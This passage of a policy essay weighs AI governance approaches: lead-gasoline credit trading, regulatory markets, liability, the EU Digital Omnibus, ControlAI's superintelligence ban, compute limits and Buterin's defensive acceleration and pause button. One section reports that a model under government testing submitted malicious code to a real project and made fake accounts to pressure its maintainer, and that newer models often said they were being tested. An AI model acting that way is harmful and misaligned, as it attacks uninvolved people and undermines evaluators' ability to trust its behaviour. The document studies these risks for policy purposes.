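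a16z also has money at stake, because it invests in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that a16z and OpenAI have backed super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and their leaders and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The donors include Andreessen, but also Anthropic, which has supported more regulation than a16z has. None of this makes a16z's arguments wrong, but it complicates Verdon's fourth premise, because companies can use political influence to keep rules away as well as to write them.

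### How the United States phased out leaded gasoline

Prices carry knowledge only about costs that somebody pays. Refiners added lead to gasoline because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Drivers paid for the lead but not for the damage it did to children's brains, so refiners had a financial reason to keep adding it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited lead in gasoline and let refiners decide how to meet the limits. From 1980, large refiners had to keep the average across all their gasoline, leaded and unleaded, to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon. But newer cars needed unleaded gasoline, and as its share of sales grew, refiners could put more lead into each leaded gallon. A refiner whose sales were half unleaded could use 1 gram per leaded gallon, and one whose sales were three-quarters unleaded could use 2 grams. The EPA fixed this in 1982 by applying the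 limit to leaded gasoline alone.

| From | Average lead allowed per leaded gallon |
|---|---|
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams |
| January 1996 | None: ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles |

Refiners could also trade credits. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million leaded gallons under the 1.1-gram limit. The more modern one can cheaply get down to 0.9 grams and sell the 20 million grams it saves as credits to the older one, which can then use 1.3 grams. Together they use 220 million grams of lead, the same as if each had met the limit alone, but the reduction happens where it costs least.

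The EPA did not have to know which refinery that was. It knew that lead was harmful, which is scientific knowledge, and the refiners knew their own equipment. From 1985 they could also bank credits for later use, and the agency estimated this would save them more than $200 million. Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, found that trading encouraged refineries with low costs to install new equipment and let those with high costs put it off.

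But the phase-out came very late. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, yet a government committee soon found no grounds for a ban and called for more research. For decades Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, opposed any restriction on lead without proof that it harmed the public. The country could survive that mistake and correct it, but waiting for proof is a much worse policy when the first serious harm may be irreversible, as in the example of firms that each risk destroying everyone.

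AI also lacks much of what made the lead rules work. A chemist can measure the lead in a gallon of gasoline, and a gram from one refinery does about as much harm as a gram from another, so it made sense to let refiners trade the right to use it. Doctors could also measure lead in blood. The American average fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead, so the EPA could see that the reductions were working.

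Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. Regulators can count the computation used in training, but that is a poor substitute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If so, a developer could stay under a fixed limit and, after two years, match a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation.

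### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) share Verdon's premise that nobody can reliably forecast a complex system, but conclude in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that governments should be ready to intervene early. They point out that failures can cascade through connected systems. For example, a power cut can take down the internet, which can cause more power cuts. Many AI products run on the same few models, so a defect in one model can appear in many products at once.

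When harm grows exponentially, so does the damage done by delay, but the cost of a precaution often grows only linearly. Harm that doubles every week is 1,024 times as large after ten weeks, while ten weeks of extra safeguards cost only ten times as much as one week. In such cases, Kolt and his co-authors therefore want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They also want regulators to revise rules as they learn more.

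This is a good argument for extra safeguards on an AI system that runs a power grid. It is a weaker argument for a broad limit on AI, because lost growth compounds too. An economy that grows at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent is about 22 per cent smaller after fifty years. Regulators also have to guess which small problems will spread, and they will often guess wrong.

Kolt and colleagues also favour open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. Hayek distrusted such discretion because it makes the government's actions harder to predict. A regulator could publish in advance what evidence would lead it to change a rule. Companies could then plan around those criteria, but the criteria might still miss a danger nobody had thought of.

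*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments should learn from past interventions in ecosystems, economies and public health instead of starting from scratch with AI.

### Mechanisms designed for uncertainty

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation. The government would set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The scheme differs from self-regulation because the companies would not choose the outcomes.

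One danger is that companies will look for a lenient regulator, as banks looked for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and found that governments could easily get the incentives wrong. If governments reward regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the regulators may have little reason to improve their methods. Bova and his colleagues propose rewarding regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

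A deeper problem is that the government has to be able to observe the outcome. A regulator whose clients run a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year has a 98 per cent chance of a clean record after twenty years. A regulator whose clients run a tenth of that risk has a 99.8 per cent chance. The government could learn almost nothing from twenty years of results about which was better. Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their model won't work in all circumstances.

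Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. California's SB 813 proposed a similar bargain, which The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* describes as liability shields in exchange for opt-in compliance. The state did not enact SB 813 in 2025, but it did pass SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress had not passed any federal framework by August 2026, when the Fortune piece appeared.

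The liability shield is the weak point of such a bargain. It gives developers a reason to join, but if a certifier approves a dangerous model, the victims may bear the losses. Careless developers may also decline to join.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats regulatory markets as one possible setting for tools that price, measure and reduce AI risk. Liability is one such tool, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use its own knowledge to prevent that harm. If an insurer covers part of the damages, it also has a reason to inspect the company.

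But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose one worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, because bankruptcy limits its losses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm. This would help only if smaller accidents come before the disaster.

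A government can also tie rules to measured capabilities. It might, for example, require stronger security once tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The government does not have to predict when a model will gain that ability, but it does have to detect it, and tests can miss abilities that appear only when someone gives the model better tools or further training.

AI can also progress faster than expected. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark to resist AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over a quarter of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier. A government that wants to act at a threshold therefore needs to test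 often and prepare its response in advance.

Disclosure rules could help by bringing knowledge from a few companies to the public without anyone directing the research. In a joint article in *Time* in October 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about superintelligence than Ball is, agreed that leading companies should disclose important new capabilities, explain why they think their systems are safe and protect whistleblowers.

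### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act shows that a central authority can misjudge how long its own rules will take to work out. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and gave AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

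The delay is partly a knowledge problem. The Act sets out duties in general terms and leaves the technical details to European standards bodies, which had not finished them. Legislators had misjudged how long this would take. Companies that prepared early spent money that slower rivals could put off spending, and the late change made planning harder for all.

But legislators corrected the mistake before the duties applied. Kolt and colleagues had expected the Act to be difficult to amend, and amending it took about eight months from the European Commission's proposal in November 2025. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties. As Hayek's argument would suggest, the EU found it easier to forbid one recognisable harm than to work out detailed duties for many different uses.

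The Omnibus is therefore evidence that legislators can revise central rules, at least when they have time. They could take eight months to change a deadline, but a harm that doubled every week would grow more than a billionfold in that time if nothing else stopped it.

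## Leahy's proposed ban and Buterin's defensive technology

Leahy and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, both doubt that anyone can foresee how AI will develop, but they still want to act. Leahy wants governments to ban superintelligence, while Buterin wants people to build defences that would help against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### Leahy's case for stopping

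In the interview with Modern CTO, Leahy compares AI development to driving through thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. The driver can stop or slow to a crawl without knowing where the cliff is. Verdon would leave AI alone because its future is hard to predict, but Leahy sees that difficulty as a reason to stop developing it.

The analogy assumes that there is a cliff, which ignorance alone can't establish. Leahy expects one mainly because of how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a training process adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a neural network, and its developers mostly don't know why it behaves as it does. In *The Compendium* (2024), a long statement of the case, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to keep control of AI that outsmarts humanity. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript*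 (2025), Leahy says that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, he would expect it to win.

A system that nobody understands might be harmless, but many people doubt it because, as Buterin explains in *My techno-optimism* (2023), almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no humans in the way. Verdon's own view that nature favours whatever captures more energy gives another reason for doubt.

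Before he turned to prohibition, Leahy worked at Conjecture on "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow. He discussed it in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He now says he could accept superintelligence if scientists learned to control it, which he thinks might take three generations.

### What ControlAI would prohibit

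*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by ControlAI's staff, aims to prevent human extinction from AI for at least twenty years through an agreement among countries. It would prohibit AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment its developers confine it to, and superintelligence. Regulators would also license large data centres and training runs.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour separate superintelligence from its "precursors", such as advanced chips and today's best models. They think every country should ban superintelligence immediately, whatever other countries do, because an uncontrollable system threatens the government that hosts it. Precursors have uses in medicine, industry and war, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. They would therefore restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only once enough countries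 have joined.

Leahy would make it a crime to try to build a superintelligence, just as it is a crime to try to build a nuclear bomb. He takes his definition of superintelligence from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and paraphrases it as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He admits the definition is broad, and says it has to be because nobody knows where the threshold is.

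By Hayek's standard, a developer should be able to tell in advance whether a project is legal. Under Leahy's ban, neither the developer nor the prosecutor could be sure until the system existed, which is a real weakness in a criminal law. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the rules on precursors, because an inspector can count chips and check whether a company is using AI to design its next model.

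Limits on computation can also give inspectors time. Suppose countries forbid training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations and cap each data centre at 10²⁰ operations a second. A data centre running at the cap would need at least 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to finish a forbidden run.

But such limits go out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will halve thirty times in ControlAI's twenty years and fall about a billionfold. A training run that once took 10²⁷ operations would take 10¹⁸, which a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do in about 17 minutes. The trend can hardly continue that far, and a ban would slow the research behind it. Still, Leahy and Alfour report that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from perhaps $43,000 in 2019. They use the example to show that banning new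 American data centres would not be enough, but it is also a problem for their own plan.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with this by restricting research as well as hardware. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips, and stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Policing research is much more intrusive than counting chips, and officials would have to judge which ideas are dangerous.

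Some of ControlAI's proposed penalties also require a lot of judgement. Leahy and Alfour suggest sanctions or trade embargoes on countries that "automate too much of their economy". To apply that rule, someone would have to decide how much automation is too much, which is close to the kind of planning Hayek thought impossible. The ban does not need this rule and would be easier to defend without it.

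### The nuclear precedent

Leahy's slogan for enforcement, "trust but verify", is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous during nuclear arms talks. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. By contrast, the 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

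Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have also gone better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine today. But a ban on superintelligence would face much stronger commercial pressure, because AI companies make money from each step towards it, while nobody makes money from a half-built bomb.

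### Whether developers can control their systems

Evidence from 2026 supports Leahy's claim that developers don't fully control their models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

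The testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so the incident does not show how it would behave in ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

Axios's November article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies doubt their strongest internal models are safe to release. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. These are opinions, but they come from people close to the models.

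None of this shows that a government could control such systems any better. A government institute did discover something important about a private company's model, but its own test reached an uninvolved outsider. Leahy's ban, however, requires less of governments than controlling these systems. Just as officials can close a bridge without knowing how to repair it, they can stop a company from training a model without understanding how the model works.

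### Whether countries would keep to a ban

The United States or China could sign an agreement and still build a superintelligence in secret. The usual reply is that the necessary chips come from few places. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Large data centres also draw as much power as a city and are hard to hide. An essay in Persuasion argues that the industry's size makes monitoring possible, but warns that more efficient chips and algorithms could end that within a few years.

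The longer a secret project takes, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they had a 20 per cent chance of finding one in any given year, they would catch a five-year project about two-thirds of the time and a one-year project only a fifth of the time. China is also trying to build its own chip supply, and chips companies already own will keep working whatever ASML does.

A country would have little reason to cheat on a ban on superintelligence if it believed it could not control what it built. That makes the ban easier to keep than a ban on an ordinary weapon, but only if leaders share Leahy's fear. A leader who thinks control is likely, or that a rival is already cheating, may prefer to race.

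AI models that anyone can download pose another problem. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting cheap Chinese models of this kind. They warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). A treaty cannot recall copies that people already have. ControlAI could answer that these models are not superintelligence and that the ban concerns future systems. But people can train the models further and use them for AI research, so each new release reduces the work a secret project would have to do to build superintelligence.

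Verdon's objection about surveillance is overstated for now, because a threshold of 16 advanced chips affects businesses and laboratories rather than people with laptops. It will become more convincing as dangerous models need less hardware. If one could eventually run on a home computer, enforcing a ban would require the kind of monitoring he fears.

Companies might also capture the body that enforces the ban. A flat prohibition gives them less to lobby for than a licensing scheme in which officials decide case by case, but ControlAI wants both a prohibition and licensing. Militaries are another difficulty for the ban. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that they are the most likely builders of a disastrous superintelligence, and that governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default.

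In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, making AI companies disclose more, and distributing power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Distributing power would reduce the danger of capture but give inspectors more companies to watch.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the bill would cover systems people already use, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said that a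 narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that mountains made Switzerland hard to invade and helped its people govern themselves without a powerful ruler. Where attack is easy, he says, people either live in constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power. He therefore wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, especially those that work without anyone in charge. He calls this defensive acceleration (d/acc) and divides the technologies into four areas.

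| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Satellite internet, and local supplies that keep people going when trade stops |
| Biology | Air filtering, early detection of epidemics, vaccines that many countries can make |
| Computer security | Secure chips, and cryptography that proves a fact about someone without revealing who they are |
| Information | Community Notes, which adds context to posts when people who usually disagree both approve it |

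Buterin separates computer security from information because people can usually agree who the attacker is when somebody steals a password, but not when somebody spreads a disputed claim.

Buterin thinks unrestricted acceleration fails because it does nothing about technologies that favour attack, and that central control fails because the danger often comes from the centre. He points out that government-funded virus research may have caused the COVID pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He ran nine small social media polls asking whether people would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. Most respondents chose delay in every poll. Such polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but the results led Buterin to wonder whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might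 be more popular than licensing.

He disagrees with Verdon about how societies solve problems. He says the ozone layer is recovering because people deliberately made it recover. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, phased out certain chemicals and left companies to find substitutes. That is top-down governance, and it resembles Leahy's ban more than a new defensive technology. Ozone damage also built up slowly enough for scientists to measure it and governments to respond, which may not be true of harm from AI.

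Even a decentralized system needs people to keep it decentralized. Ethereum runs on several competing programs, and one of them, Prysm, once ran more than 70 per cent of the network. Its share fell below 45 per cent after people worked to reduce it, and Buterin stresses that the market did not do this automatically. He worries that superintelligent systems would be harder to balance, because the strongest might improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up.

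Markets also tend to underfund defence, since a person who pays for clean air in a station protects everyone who passes through. Buterin has helped develop quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but $100 if one person gives $100. A common pool makes up the difference between the donations and the amount received, so no official has to choose the projects. But somebody has to fill the pool, and Buterin concedes that the method tends to become a popularity contest.

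### The pause button

Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that building defences might be enough if strong AI were 50 years away. But they said superintelligence could arrive in about six years, so governments also had to slow down the dangerous technologies. He called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and responded by proposing two fallback measures in *d/acc*. One is legal liability, which he would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it.

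Buterin's other proposal, which he would choose only if liability proved too weak, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Each industrial AI machine would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from all three of a set of international bodies, at least one of which would have no ties to the military. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so the bodies could not shut down one company or exempt one army. Consumer devices would be unaffected.

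The length of the pause is reasonable. If algorithms kept improving at the rate above, developers would need about 27 months to make up for a tenfold cut in computation and about 53 months for a hundredfold cut. Buterin calls the measure a stopgap because he expects that within five years a laptop will do whatever a supercomputer can do today. Five years looks too short. If chips also doubled in speed every two years, a laptop would become about four times as powerful each year, and would need about ten years to match a cluster that is a million times as powerful today.

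The pause button is top-down governance, but it requires far less of the people in charge than planning does. They decide each week whether industrial AI may run, but cannot tell anyone what to build. They still have to recognise danger in time, and any one of them can stop the whole industry out of caution, by mistake or to extract a concession. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in a given week, because of a strike or a computer fault, the chance of an accidental shutdown within a year would be about 14 per cent.

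A critic quoted by Coinlive called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

### Verdon and Buterin in 2026

Verdon and Buterin debated for about an hour and a half on the a16z crypto show in March 2026. According to a16z crypto's summary in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), Verdon argues for going faster because progress is the only way forward, while Buterin argues that we must accelerate carefully or risk losing control. The two spent about eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that people run themselves, and about eight on whether to slow AI down.

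Leahy and Buterin both want people to have AI that no company or government controls, and both fear that a few organisations will use AI to dominate everyone else. In December 2026, Buterin argued against a plan, which he attributed to Scott Alexander's writing, for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that he prefers open models, widely shared defences and international oversight.

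Buterin thinks people can steer acceleration by choosing which technologies to speed up, and that they should be able to slow AI in an emergency. Verdon doubts that anyone can steer it, though the pause button would fit his own rule that only a few bits of control should come from the centre. If he rejects the button, he must object either to the power it gives the three bodies or to their judgement about when to use it.

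### Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Buterin's approach relies on defence that "keeps pace with offense" (quoted in CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*). It is more plausible that defence can keep pace with some dangers than with others.

In biology, several imperfect defences can combine to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. Air filtering that halves transmission cuts that to 1.25, so 1,000 new cases still grow to about 9,300 ten rounds later. If 60 per cent of people also wear masks or stay home, halving the infections they cause, the number falls to 0.875 and 1,000 new cases shrink to about 260. Like Ashby's tortoise shell, air filters protect people without anyone having to know which threat is coming. But if a disease were as contagious as measles, and each person might infect 15 others, they would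 still infect more than 5 with the same measures in place. The measures would also have to be in place before an outbreak, and fitting filters to most of the world's buildings would take years.

Defenders can fix most of the software flaws an attacker would find if they search first with an AI tool as good as the attacker's. If the attacker's tool is better, some flaws will remain, and one may be enough for an attack. That is a good reason to give defenders wide access to strong models, but an open release gives attackers the same models on the same day. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected users, it gave some defenders a head start by relying on the kind of central gatekeeper that Buterin distrusts.

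Buterin doesn't expect defence to hold for long against a superintelligence. In *My techno-optimism*, he writes that somebody will eventually build one unless a world government watches every small group with a few chips, and that people operating tools by hand could not match it. He therefore wants people to merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading their minds. This plan works only if brain-computer technology matures before independent superintelligence arrives, so it depends on a forecast about two complex fields.
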